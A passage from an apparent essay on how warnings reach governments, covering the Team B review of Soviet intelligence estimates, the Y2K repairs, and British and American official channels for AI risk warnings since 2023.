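3. Americans regard nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts expected Soviet leaders to be content once they could deter an attack.
4. Russian history, Soviet military writing and the nature of the regime suggest otherwise. Soviet leaders see nuclear weapons as one instrument among many, and believe that a well-prepared country could fight and win a nuclear war.
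5. The analysts looked at missiles, bombers, civil defence and anti-submarine research separately, and found none of them decisive. Together these programmes look like preparations to win.
6. The Soviet Union is therefore seeking superiority. Within ten years it may expect to be strong enough to challenge the West directly, and a shorter-term threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

The first two steps are sound. The forecasts of the 1960s had failed largely because of a wrong assumption about Soviet aims, which more missile photographs would not have corrected.

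Step 4 is much weaker. Team B took belligerent statements to Soviet audiences as sincere and conciliatory statements to Westerners as attempts to influence them. It attributed Soviet caution in past crises to military weakness, so it expected the caution to fade as Soviet forces grew stronger. Each reading is plausible alone, but together they leave very little that Soviet leaders could have said or done that would count against the theory.

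Team B also left out American forces, except for occasional perspective. A reader could learn a lot about the Soviet build-up without learning that the United States had more warheads. According to Garthoff, the United States still had 9,200 warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000 in 1980, after several years of rapid Soviet growth.

### The missing submarine detector

American missile submarines were safe as long as the Soviet navy couldn't find them. In their 1975 estimate, the agencies gave the Soviet navy little chance of detecting and tracking them in the open ocean within ten years. Team B thought this far too confident, because the Soviet Union was investing heavily in ways to find submarines without sound, for example from magnetic disturbances or surface wakes. Given that effort, the members found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand". They suggested that the Soviet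 Union might already have deployed one without the Americans noticing.

The heavy spending cited in this argument does make a working detector more likely, but seeing no sign of one should normally make it less likely, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose the spending has persuaded an analyst that there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden detector. The Soviet Union is good at keeping secrets, so if the detector exists, there is a 60 percent chance that American intelligence sees no sign of it. If there is no detector, the chance of seeing no sign is 95 percent, and the other 5 percent are false alarms. In 1,000 situations like this, the analyst should expect:

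| | No sign | Some sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector exists | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| No detector exists | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

American intelligence sees no sign of a detector in 880 cases, and a detector exists in 120 of those, or about 14 percent. Seeing no sign therefore lowers the probability of a detector from 20 percent to about 14. If Soviet secrecy made the Americans equally likely to see nothing whether or not a detector existed, the probability would stay at 20 percent. It would rise only if they were more likely to see nothing when a detector existed. That can happen, for instance when scientists who have been publishing on a method suddenly stop, but Team B was pointing to research that continued.

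Frisch and Peierls had been more careful in 1940. They had seen no sign of a German separation plant, and they didn't take that as a hint that one existed. It is tempting to draw that inference about any secretive rival, including China in warnings about AI.

Garthoff says that Team B was alarmed by a lack of intelligence on these Soviet methods. That is slightly unfair, since the panel cited plenty of evidence of research and lacked only evidence of a working system. It also asked for a thorough review by neutral scientists and rightly said that the chance of Soviet success was not zero. Even a small chance of losing the submarines could justify spending on countermeasures. But the high stakes didn't make a detector more likely to exist, and the threat never materialised.

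### What later evidence showed

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. He was himself a former CIA analyst, and he treats some of Team B's hedged statements as firm forecasts, such as its estimate of "perhaps 500" Backfire bombers, a new type whose purpose the agencies disputed. Still, nearly all of Team B's errors exaggerated the threat.

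| Team B in 1976 | Later evidence, as reported by Garthoff |
|---|---|
| Perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, with the ability to attack the United States | 235 Backfires, which the Soviet Union deployed and trained for war in Europe and Asia |
| The SS-16 mobile missile programme would continue, and the Soviet Union could convert shorter-range SS-20s to reach America | The Soviet Union deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s |
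| Civil defence could hold casualties in a nuclear war to an acceptable level | The CIA estimated 15 million immediate deaths even with full sheltering and evacuation |
| Civilian needs did not limit strategic forces and were unlikely to | CIA analysts found in 1982 that military spending had grown about 2 percent a year since 1976, with almost no growth in weapons procurement |

The spending figures don't prove that civilian needs caused the slowdown, but they do contradict the picture of a relentless build-up.

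Team B made a stronger claim about the Backfire bomber in its list of main points than in the same report's detailed paper. In the detailed paper, the panel admitted that one could argue the bomber was meant only for targets near the Soviet Union, because there were few tankers to refuel it, crews had done little refuelling practice, its flights were fairly short, and it was not using Arctic bases. In the list of main points, the panel wrote that the Backfire "clearly possesses intercontinental capability" and did not mention tankers. Elsewhere, Team B observed that policymakers normally read only the summaries of intelligence estimates.

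The dispute over missile accuracy had larger consequences. Many Americans came to fear a "window of vulnerability", a period in the 1980s when Soviet missiles could destroy nearly all American missiles in their silos. A warhead has to land close to a silo to destroy it. Halving the miss distance helps about as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful, so small errors in estimating accuracy matter a lot.

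Podvig (2008) checked the American figures in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry. Each distance below is the radius of a circle within which half the warheads should land.

| Soviet missiles | US estimate before Team B | US estimate afterwards | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation with several independently aimed warheads | 470 m | 400 m | 650–700 m |
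| Improved versions, in service from 1979 | 280 m | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

Soviet tests covered a shorter distance than a wartime attack would have, so the real accuracy may have been worse.

According to Soviet documents obtained by Podvig, the agencies were already overestimating Soviet missiles when Team B, an outside panel, told them they were underestimating them. The documents contradict Garthoff's belief that the estimates of the early 1970s had been too low.

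It is less clear how much of the later error came from Team B. Podvig links the revision from 470 to 400 metres to Team B's challenge, but considers this change minor by itself. The more damaging mistake was that American analysts took the improved missiles, which the Soviet Union began testing in October 1977, for the advanced weapons they had expected to see in the 1980s. Garthoff blames the analysts' reading of the tests, not Team B.

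In 1978 the agencies projected that no more than about 17 of 1,000 American silo-based missiles would survive a Soviet attack ten years later. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet Union barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier.

Soviet intentions are harder to check. Podvig finds that the modernisation of the 1970s focused on the ability to survive an attack and retaliate. The Soviet Union strengthened its silos, developed mobile missiles and built communications that could work during a nuclear war. It also worked on a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate, but did not deploy it at the time, which would be odd for a government intent on a first strike.

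History News Network's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes a study that a Pentagon contractor completed in 1995. The researchers concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. Nearly all the former Soviet officials they interviewed said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. One general recalled that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button during a 1972 exercise.

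But the same interviews support Team B on two points. The Soviet Union did want superiority, especially in the number of its land-based missiles, and its leaders had not ruled out striking first if they thought an attack was coming. Team B seems to have been mostly wrong about Soviet motives. The officials described a fear of falling behind, and both they and Podvig stress the power of the defence industry, which kept producing missiles for its own reasons. As Podvig recognises, retired officials have an interest in making their old plans sound defensive, so the documents are better evidence.

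### The case for Team B

The history of underestimates gave the advisory board a legitimate reason to want a second opinion. The agencies had underestimated Soviet military spending as well as missile numbers. Team B pointed out that a source with access to the Soviet military budget for 1970 had recently shown it to be twice the American estimate. The agencies accepted that they had been making an error of this size for 10 to 12 years.

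Some of Team B's criticism was also useful. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the two technical panels had contributed constructively and that Pipes's panel had made some valid technical points. The agencies' 1976 estimate described Soviet civil defence as more extensive than they had understood, although Garthoff notes that the CIA had begun re-examining the subject before Team B complained.

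Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of Team B's members in separate comments published with the committee's review. He argued that if the purpose was to find out why the estimates had been misleading, it made sense to pick people who disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962 would have needed sceptics of the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that had turned out not to exist.

This is a good argument for asking dissenters to attack an official view. But somebody then has to compare their case with the strongest opposing one, and the 1976 exercise had no panel that thought the estimates were too alarming. Garthoff suggests the government needed a more imaginative "Team C".

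Team B was also correcting a mistake that the agencies had already started to correct. Its members acknowledged that the estimates of the previous two years had been more realistic. The agencies then erred in the other direction, and from 1978 to 1985 even their lowest forecasts of Soviet missile warheads were too high.

### The Senate review and the leak

The Senate committee published its findings in February 1978. It endorsed the idea of outside review, but said the choice of members had predetermined the panel's conclusions on Soviet objectives. It also said Pipes's panel had spent too much time criticising old estimates instead of producing alternatives to the 1976 estimate, the task the organisers had agreed on. The agencies contributed to the problem by sending fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents.

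The senators disagreed about what this meant. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker, and noted that a single estimate could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to say which side was right about the Soviet Union. He argued that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without judging its accuracy. He had a point, since a biased panel can still reach a correct conclusion. But the committee could not have determined which side was right in 1978, because the best evidence was in Soviet files.

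By then details of the argument had reached the press, most prominently in the New York Times on 26 December 1976, although Bush and the advisory board's new chairman, Leo Cherne, had both ordered secrecy. The committee could not establish who had leaked the details. It described the published accounts as garbled and one-sided, and rejected one article's claim that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees".

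This leak is the clearest distortion in the episode. The document Bush received carried a note that it was one part of an experiment and did not represent his views or those of the agencies. Newspapers wrongly reported that it had overturned the official position.

### From Team B to the Reagan build-up

Writers disagree about how much Team B influenced the government. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, defends the panel in its *Intelligence Report of Team B* and asserts that it changed how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat, but the introduction gives no example of an estimate that changed. Podvig cites one in which the agencies wrote that the Soviet Union rejected American ideas of strategic stability and aimed to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war", and he attributes this partly to Team B.

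Garthoff thinks Team B's direct effect was small. Some CIA statements about Soviet objectives became more cautious, and the panel encouraged Air Force intelligence, which already agreed with it. His account fits the dates better, because the three military services had dissented along similar lines in 1974, two years before Team B existed, and by March 1980 the CIA was again describing the balance as approximate parity.

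Outside government, the argument spread through the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned against détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union. Garthoff reports that some members of the advisory board were helping to organise the committee at about the time they were pressing for the competitive analysis. In July 1977 Pipes published "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". But Nitze had written publicly about a Soviet advantage in January 1976, before the panel existed. The campaign and the secret document shared people and arguments, so similar wording in the two is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

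Some of these people gained power under President Ronald Reagan. William Casey, who had belonged to both the advisory board and the Committee on the Present Danger, became director of the CIA in 1981. Pipes joined the National Security Council staff and started an inquiry into what the CIA had done with his panel's work. Garthoff calls the inquiry a personal interest of Pipes's that the administration did not pursue.

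Podvig argues that fear of the window of vulnerability opened the way for new missiles, including the land-based MX, and eventually for Reagan's missile-defence programme. *Team B*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asks whether the panel contributed to the build-up, and its subtitle, "The trillion dollar experiment", suggests a very large effect. The panel may well have helped to make the fear respectable. But the Soviet missile tests of 1977 and the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 would have alarmed Washington without it, and the evidence above does not connect its report to any particular weapons decision.

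The government's need for the MX missile did not depend entirely on the danger of a disarming Soviet attack. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft reported that such an attack was virtually impossible, but still recommended building the missile and putting it in the existing silos.

### How a hierarchy loses information

Team B strengthened a warning beyond what the evidence could support. Information can also weaken as it passes up through a bureaucracy, even when every official is trying to be accurate. The economist Anthony Downs described this problem in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). If each of *n* levels passes on a share *p* of what it receives, the top receives *pⁿ* of the original information.

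If material passes through six levels and each passes on 80 percent of what it receives, the top receives 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent, of the original. Nearly three-quarters is lost, even though each level drops only a fifth of what reaches it.

The formula assumes that every level cuts the same share, and it doesn't account for which parts are cut. A president has no time to read everything, so a summary that omits the least important three-quarters may be what is needed. The danger is that officials drop the qualifications, or whatever they think their superiors would rather not hear. A single intermediary can also add objections, as Compton did when he attached a rebuttal to the Franck Report.

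The Soviet estimates lost both alarming and reassuring information in this way. Team B complained that the summaries of the relevant estimates between 1966 and 1974 did not mention civil defence, although the agencies were collecting evidence of a growing programme. Garthoff describes a 1969 draft in which the analysts wrote that the Soviet Union would not find it feasible to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Richard Helms, then Director of Central Intelligence, deleted the passage after an aide to Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird objected.

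Downs recommended giving leaders more than one source of information, so that no single chain of officials controls what they learn. Team B was one attempt to do this. The right to dissent was another that took less effort, and it worked in 1969, when the State Department's intelligence bureau put the deleted passage back into the estimate as its own dissent.

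## Y2K and the backlash against a warning that was heeded

In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote to President Bill Clinton about the "year 2000" problem, or Y2K. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the experts had invented the danger.

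### The two-digit fault

Programmers dropped the "19" from years because storage was scarce. In an oral history by Columbia Engineering, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin traces the habit to punch cards, which held about 80 characters each. Memory in 1960 cost roughly a million times as much as it did in the late 1990s, according to The New York Review of Books. Programmers also expected their programs to be replaced long before 2000, but companies kept them and built new ones on top.

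A program with two-digit years measures time by subtracting one pair of digits from another:

| Calculation | In 1999 | In 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Age of a woman born in 1934 | 99 − 34 = 65 | 00 − 34 = −34 |
| Simple interest at 5 percent on $1,000 lent in 1995 | 99 − 95 = 4 years, so $200 | 00 − 95 = −95 years, so −$4,750 |

The correct answers for 2000 are 66 years and $250. A pension program that ignored the minus sign would calculate the woman's age as 34 and might stop her payments.

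Programs that handled future dates began to fail well before 2000. In the late 1980s a British grocer received tinned meat with a use-by date of January 2000, and its computer rejected the delivery as more than 80 years old. Hartford Insurance had to start repairs in 1988 because its seven-year bonds would crash its software from 1993, according to an Economist article quoted in Moynihan's *The Rallying Cry of The Economist* (1997).

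Finding all the dates was much harder than correcting one. A programmer could easily correct a date by widening the year to four digits, or by adding a rule such as "read 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049", though the rule only postponed the problem. But dates appeared about once every 50 lines, often in programs that nobody had documented, according to a Newsweek article that Moynihan placed in the Congressional Record (1997). BankBoston had 60 million lines to check, which at that rate would contain about 1.2 million dates. Programs also fed data to one another, so changing the date format in one meant changing it in others.

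### From a 1978 complaint to a presidential council

Peter de Jager noticed the Y2K fault in 1978 as a computer operator for IBM in Canada. He told Columbia Engineering that his boss had said to relax, because somebody would fix it in the next 22 years. De Jager later told the Dutch magazine Computable that everyone in the business knew about the problem but hardly anyone publicised it. On 1 January 1990 an office system at his workplace malfunctioned because it stored the year as a single digit. He then set his own computer to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999, switched it off and waited. When he restarted it, it showed a date in 1984.

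His first article on the subject, in March 1993, got little attention. That September, the trade magazine Computerworld published another under the headline "Doomsday 2000", which he did not choose, according to IT World Canada. The article told computing managers that the faulty date standard would cost billions of dollars.

In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1999), Moynihan credited John Westergaard, a financial analyst and friend, with alerting him to the problem in conversations that began in 1995. Westergaard was passing on other people's warnings, so Moynihan looked for corroboration. On 13 February 1996 he asked the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, to look into the problem. Its analyst Richard Nunno reported on 7 June that the problem was "indeed serious" and that fixing it would be costly and slow.

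Moynihan sent these findings to Clinton on 31 July. He urged Clinton to appoint an aide to direct the federal repairs, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). That September he introduced a bill to set up a commission.

Clinton did not make the appointment for 18 months. When two House Republicans repeated the request in July 1997, the White House budget office had no comment, according to Route Fifty's *Hill calls for 2000 czar* (1997). In February 1998 Clinton chose John Koskinen, a former budget official, according to Government Executive's *The Year 2000 Czar* (1998). He created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion for Koskinen to chair. Around that time Representative Steve Horn graded 24 federal agencies on their repairs, giving three an A and five an F, according to Government Executive (1998).

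The appointment was instrumental uptake, since Clinton did what Moynihan had asked. The warnings' overall effect is less clear. The Social Security Administration had been repairing its programs since about 1989, and BankBoston recognised the danger early in 1995. The approaching date would eventually have forced other organisations to act. De Jager and Moynihan probably persuaded some of them to start sooner, which mattered because large repairs took years.

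### Why the warning led to action

Everyone knew when the policy window for Y2K would close, although such windows usually open and close unpredictably. No official could postpone the year 2000 or hope that the danger would arrive under a successor.

Doubters could also test the claim themselves, far more easily than anyone in 1939 could test Szilard's fears about uranium. When a Scottish bank set its main computer's clock forward, the machine began calculating in pounds, shillings and pence, which Britain had abandoned in 1971. Hawaiian Electric ran a similar test on its power system. "Basically, it just stopped working," an analyst told Newsweek. De Jager said his job was to get people to run such tests, and he invited them to attack him in print if he was wrong.

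The Y2K problem already had a remedy. The Economist reported in 1997 that firms about a year into the repairs were finding them slow and expensive but fairly straightforward. The Franck group, by contrast, couldn't show that a demonstration of the atomic bomb would make Japan surrender.

Firms also had reason to fear lawsuits. In 1997 a Michigan shop sued the makers of its sales terminals because the terminals could not handle credit cards that expired after 1999. One lawyer told Newsweek that claims could exceed $1 trillion, more than three times the annual cost of all US civil litigation. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2005) writes that a manager who proposed waiting would get little credit for saving money and a lot of blame if a system failed, while one who paid for a full repair could call it a success if nothing happened.

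Fear of lawsuits discouraged firms from discussing their faults openly. Congress therefore passed an act in October 1998 that limited liability for disclosures made in good faith, and another in July 1999 to discourage frivolous suits. Regulators seem to have helped too. Senator Christopher Dodd said in March 1999 that heavily regulated businesses (banks, insurers and investment firms) were furthest ahead, while health care, farming and construction lagged.

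These pressures do more to explain why the warning was heeded than to justify the response. A manager afraid of being sued would have paid for repairs even if the fault was unlikely to do much damage.

### From accounting programs to vending machines

The early evidence mostly concerned financial and administrative programs on large computers. Quiggin shows how the claim spread to personal computers and then to electronic devices of every kind. By 1998 a briefing from the House of Commons Library in London listed vending machines, safes, lifts and vehicles among the equipment that might be affected.

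Journalists did some of the exaggerating, for instance in Newsweek's headline "The Day the World Shuts Down", but insiders did too. In *You've got to be Kidding!*, De Jager (1997) wrote that without fixes, all computer programs everywhere would "go on strike", leaving no air traffic and no traffic lights.

Fears about devices centered on embedded chips, the small processors inside machines. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3 percent of them to fail. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001 percent, or 10 failures per million chips instead of 20,000 to 30,000.

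Some officials tried to calm the public. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the special committee, said in March 1999 that he expected "a bump in the road" for the United States. The Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. But the American and Australian governments announced plans to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some countries they considered unprepared.

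### What the repairs cost

The forecasts below come from 1997, when Washington Technology (1997) and Newsweek both quoted the consulting firm Gartner. Most of the later estimates are in the Senate committee's final report.

| | Forecast in 1997 | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $2.3 billion (White House budget office) to $30 billion (outside experts) | $8.34 billion (White House budget office) |
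| United States, public and private | Up to $300 billion (Gartner) | $100 billion (Commerce Department), $134 billion (the research firm IDC), $150–225 billion (Gartner) |
| World | Up to $600 billion (Gartner) | $320 billion (IDC), $300–400 billion (de Jager), $500 billion (a Newsweek journalist) |

The estimates vary so much partly because organisations counted in different ways. Many simply allowed a dollar for each line of code. Some of the money went on equipment that firms would have bought a few years later anyway, so it wasn't purely a cost of Y2K. As a side benefit of the work, many organisations drew up their first accurate list of the systems they owned, and the Defense Department learned how many of its systems were critical.

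### What failed

The Senate committee collected hundreds of reports of faults, though it could not verify each one or be sure that Y2K was the cause. The more serious faults included a failure at the ground station of a military intelligence satellite system and a problem at a bank that delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day. A boiler pump failure left 8,900 people in Russia's far east without heat, and a fault at a Ukrainian nuclear plant cut its power output by 45 percent. Hospitals in Egypt and Sweden had trouble with dialysis machines.

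Most of the other problems were small. Cash registers at Godiva's New York shop were down for up to three hours, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. A few repairs caused new faults. In Manatee County, Florida, Y2K fixes garbled the utility bills, and 20,000 customers got correct ones a month late.

The list is certainly incomplete, because firms had no reason to publicize their mistakes. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found some there. But a failure on the scale people had feared would have been impossible to hide.

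### How to tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm

The Senate committee concluded that the spending was necessary and the level of effort justified. Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted. He accepts that critical systems needed repair, but would have left nearly everything else until it broke, a policy known as "fix on failure". Neither was neutral, since the committee had spent nearly two years urging people to prepare and Quiggin had argued in 1999 that the bug might never cause harm.

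The preparedness paradox makes the dispute hard to settle, because people saw what the repairs cost but not the harm the repairs may have prevented. Mistaken forecasters can also use the paradox as an excuse by crediting any quiet outcome to the precautions. Calling Y2K an example of the paradox therefore assumes that the danger was real, which needs evidence other than the quiet New Year.

Tests on unrepaired systems are the most direct evidence of whether the warning was right. Important systems failed in tests at the Scottish bank and Hawaiian Electric, although journalists probably picked the most striking cases. Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb* reports that a British consultancy tested 4,000 popular software packages and found that 64.2 percent could produce "non-compliant results", a category that included trivial faults such as an occasional mistake. The tests of embedded chips found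 almost no problems. So the warning was right about many office and financial programs but badly wrong about devices.

Quiggin quotes the President's Council, which reported that over 70 percent of companies had Y2K glitches before 2000, while the public noticed almost none of them. The fault was therefore common, but firms could usually fix it without much trouble, which supports his policy.

He takes this argument too far. Gartner had predicted that 35 percent of failures would occur in 1999, so there should have been about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. But a year without failures doesn't mean the underlying rate is zero. If failures are independent and the expected number is three, there is about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. Gartner's ratio would then imply five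 or six critical failures in 2000. Organisations had also repaired many critical systems by then, so the lack of reported failures in 1999 is weak evidence of how unrepaired systems would have behaved.

The faults that repairers missed give a rough idea of what the repaired ones would have done. Most lasted hours or days, but organisations had extra staff standing by and few failures to deal with at once. BankBoston found that 200 of its applications needed work, and by mid-1997 it had finished only a handful. Even if a bank could fix one program in an afternoon, it might not survive 200 failing in the same week.

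### Countries and firms that did little

Quiggin's strongest evidence comes from places that prepared late or hardly at all. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. That November a British group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year. Italy did have some problems, such as failures at courthouses in Naples and Venice, and a court in Bari accidentally erased its 1999 data, but none of this justified the travel warning.

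A witness told Moynihan in 1998 that 49 Japanese banks planned to spend $249 million in total on Y2K repairs, about $5 million each, while Citicorp alone planned to spend $600 million. The comparison is imperfect because Citicorp was a huge international bank and the Japanese banks may have raised their budgets later. Still, the faults reported at Japanese banks were mostly wrong dates in passbooks and on cash machines.

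In the United States, one survey found that over 40 percent of 14 million small businesses had no plan for Y2K. Few reported failures afterwards.

One of the committee's explanations for why the late starters did so well is that they benefited from other people's repairs. When a software company corrected a widely used program, its customers abroad got the correction too, and multinational firms fixed the systems in their own foreign offices and pressed local suppliers to prepare. Quiggin objects that free-riding doesn't fit the official story, in which somebody had to check huge numbers of individual devices. His objection holds for devices, but shared repairs could easily explain much of the success of small firms that used standard software. He also asks why Australia shouldn't have waited and copied Italy, but not every country can wait for others to make the repairs first.

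Another explanation is that the late starters did more than outsiders realised. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on Y2K in December 1998, and Koskinen thought half of them weren't sure why they had come. By June 1999 more than 170 countries attended, and nearly all had serious national programmes. Many organisations then saved time by turning their computer clocks back, which postponed the real repair. This weakens the claim that such countries did nothing, but it also partly supports Quiggin by suggesting that a late, cheap effort was often enough.

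The committee also argued that the United States, with about a quarter of the world's computers, depended on them more than other countries did and had more closely linked systems. Quiggin accepts this argument for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. If anything, he says, countries with older machines should have suffered more. The evidence is thin, and the committee admitted that little was known about how automated other countries' power and telephone systems were.

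Some analysts quoted by the committee believed that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person preparing as the United States. This undercuts Quiggin's comparison, in which he describes large-scale preparation as a habit of English-speaking countries. His theory that those countries overreacted because of their courts does not explain the Danish and Dutch spending.

The repairs probably prevented serious trouble at banks, benefit agencies and other organisations with large old programs. The money spent checking ordinary devices was mostly wasted, though some checking was needed to discover that. A more selective effort would probably have cost far less, but nobody can say how much, because neither the American nor the Australian government properly compared costs with benefits afterwards. An organisation could have provided much better evidence by keeping copies of its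 unrepaired programs, running them into 2000 and recording what each failure would have cost.

### What happened to the people who gave the warning

De Jager says people first laughed at him, then called him a fearmonger once they saw that the danger was real. "If we shout from the rooftops, they accuse us of hype," he complained in 1997. AI companies would also face that charge. On 31 December 1999, he boarded a flight from Chicago to London to show that he thought flying was safe. By 6 January 2000, *Rankin On Thursday* (Rankin, 2000) was already answering claims that computer consultants had made up the whole scare.

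The backlash consisted of ridicule and suspicion rather than punishment, and part of it was unfair. When the Toronto Star asked in 1999 to photograph de Jager with his survival supplies, he said he had only the food any sensible Canadian keeps for a snowstorm, and the newspaper lost interest. But Y2K had become his full-time job, so people could reasonably ask whether he gained from the alarm. He had also told an audience in 1997 that anyone who wasn't changing code by November would not finish in time, yet plenty of late starters came through safely.

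The officials who took up the warning received more recognition than de Jager. The Senate committee gave special thanks to Moynihan, Koskinen, Horn and two financial regulators, but not to him.

The sceptics got little reward either. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that sceptics like him got "vindication, but no credit", and that hardly anyone has changed their mind. In the comments below his article, a software engineer recalls finding faults that would have affected a laboratory company serving millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin replies that he had sat on the board of an organisation with no date-dependent systems, where the official advice even included checking the microwave ovens.

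## Official channels for AI warnings since 2023

Senator Moynihan waited 18 months for President Clinton to put somebody in charge of the Y2K repairs. In 2023 the British government took about two months to put someone who had written an AI warning in charge of its AI taskforce. In the United States, the State Department paid a small firm to write a warning, and California gave some employees of AI companies a legal right to warn officials.

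### Hogarth's essay and the British taskforce

In April 2023 the Financial Times published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" by Ian Hogarth, who invested in AI start-ups and co-wrote an annual survey of the field. According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he wanted AI companies to do more alignment research, cooperate instead of competing, and be open to some government oversight. According to a column on Today in the Markets, he urged legislators to question the heads of AI laboratories under oath about safety. He also called for an international agency, modelled on the CERN physics laboratory, to research artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and so end the race between private companies.

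In June the government made him chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. The order of events limits what the essay could have caused.

| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models |
| 22 March | An open letter asks laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months |
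| 13 April | Hogarth's essay appears |
| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Hundreds of experts sign a 22-word statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| 7 June | Sunak announces an international summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | The government appoints Hogarth |

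The essay can't have led to the taskforce, because ministers had announced the taskforce the month before the essay came out. In April they said it would help Britain build and adopt safe foundation models, which was mostly industrial policy. By the summer it was mainly researching the risks of the most advanced models.

Sunak probably did most to change the taskforce's purpose. He wanted Britain to lead the world in some part of AI, and the taskforce reported directly to him and the technology secretary. After he met the three executives on 24 May, their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The experts' statement came six days later, too late to have introduced him to the idea. But the same three executives signed it alongside many academics, which may have made the idea easier to act on by showing officials who else believed it. The March letter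 had less direct effect, because no government imposed a pause, but it put the subject in the news before Hogarth wrote.

So the essay may have played only a smaller role, in helping Hogarth become chair, though he was already well known in British technology. Without the essay, he would have looked like an investor with an interest in faster progress, and a prime minister planning a safety summit might well have preferred someone else.

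Britain would probably have had an institute of some kind without him. The US government announced its own AI safety institute the same week as Britain, in November 2023, and no essayist led it. The comparison is imperfect because both governments were preparing for the same summit.

### From taskforce to AI Security Institute

The government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit, it became the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth remained its chair. Its staff test whether advanced models could help people make weapons or break into computers, and whether the models might escape human control. By the end of 2024 they had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

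Like Vannevar Bush in 1941, Hogarth could give a warning and then run part of the response. He could hire researchers and choose what they worked on. But he had asked governments to slow the race and set up an international agency, and neither happened. Sam Altman of OpenAI did testify under oath to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, though Hogarth's essay in a British newspaper seems unlikely to have prompted the hearing. The job may have made it harder for Hogarth to press his requests in public, since the institute needed the companies' goodwill to get access to their models.

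The Labour government kept the institute after Sunak lost office in July 2024. Sunak's enthusiasm seems to have mattered more for starting it than for keeping it going. Similarly, American cities found it easier to keep a letter they already sent than to introduce a new one.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on crime and national security, and would not deal with bias or free speech. The new name fits Hogarth's warning less well, because he mainly feared AI that nobody could control, rather than criminals using it. But the institute's work changed less than the new name suggests. In July 2025, for instance, it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

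At the start of 2026, the institute was a research body inside the science department. Companies gave it access to their models by agreement, and it had no legal power to demand access. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models but had not yet introduced a bill.

### The Gladstone report

The State Department commissioned its AI warning before the subject was popular. beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* quotes a summary that dates the commission to October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, while GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* dates it to November. The department gave the contract to Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that wrote such reports and briefed officials on AI safety, so the firm may have helped create the demand for the report.

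Gladstone's staff spoke to more than 200 people. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* mentions researchers and executives at frontier AI companies, cybersecurity experts, and national security officials from several countries. These interviews gave the report much of its value, because employees who could not safely criticise their companies in public could talk to Gladstone. But GZERO Media describes the interviews as being about which risks kept people up at night. If that was roughly the question, Gladstone was asking people to name their worst fears, not to estimate how likely those fears were to come true. The organisers of Team B had made a similar mistake in the question they set.

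Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, set out a plan in four stages, which Claims Journal (2024) summarises:

1. Impose interim safeguards on advanced AI, including export controls on the supply chain.
2. Use the time gained to build basic oversight and strengthen the government's own expertise.
3. Create a legal regime for developing and using AI, under a new US regulatory agency.
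4. Extend that regime to other countries.

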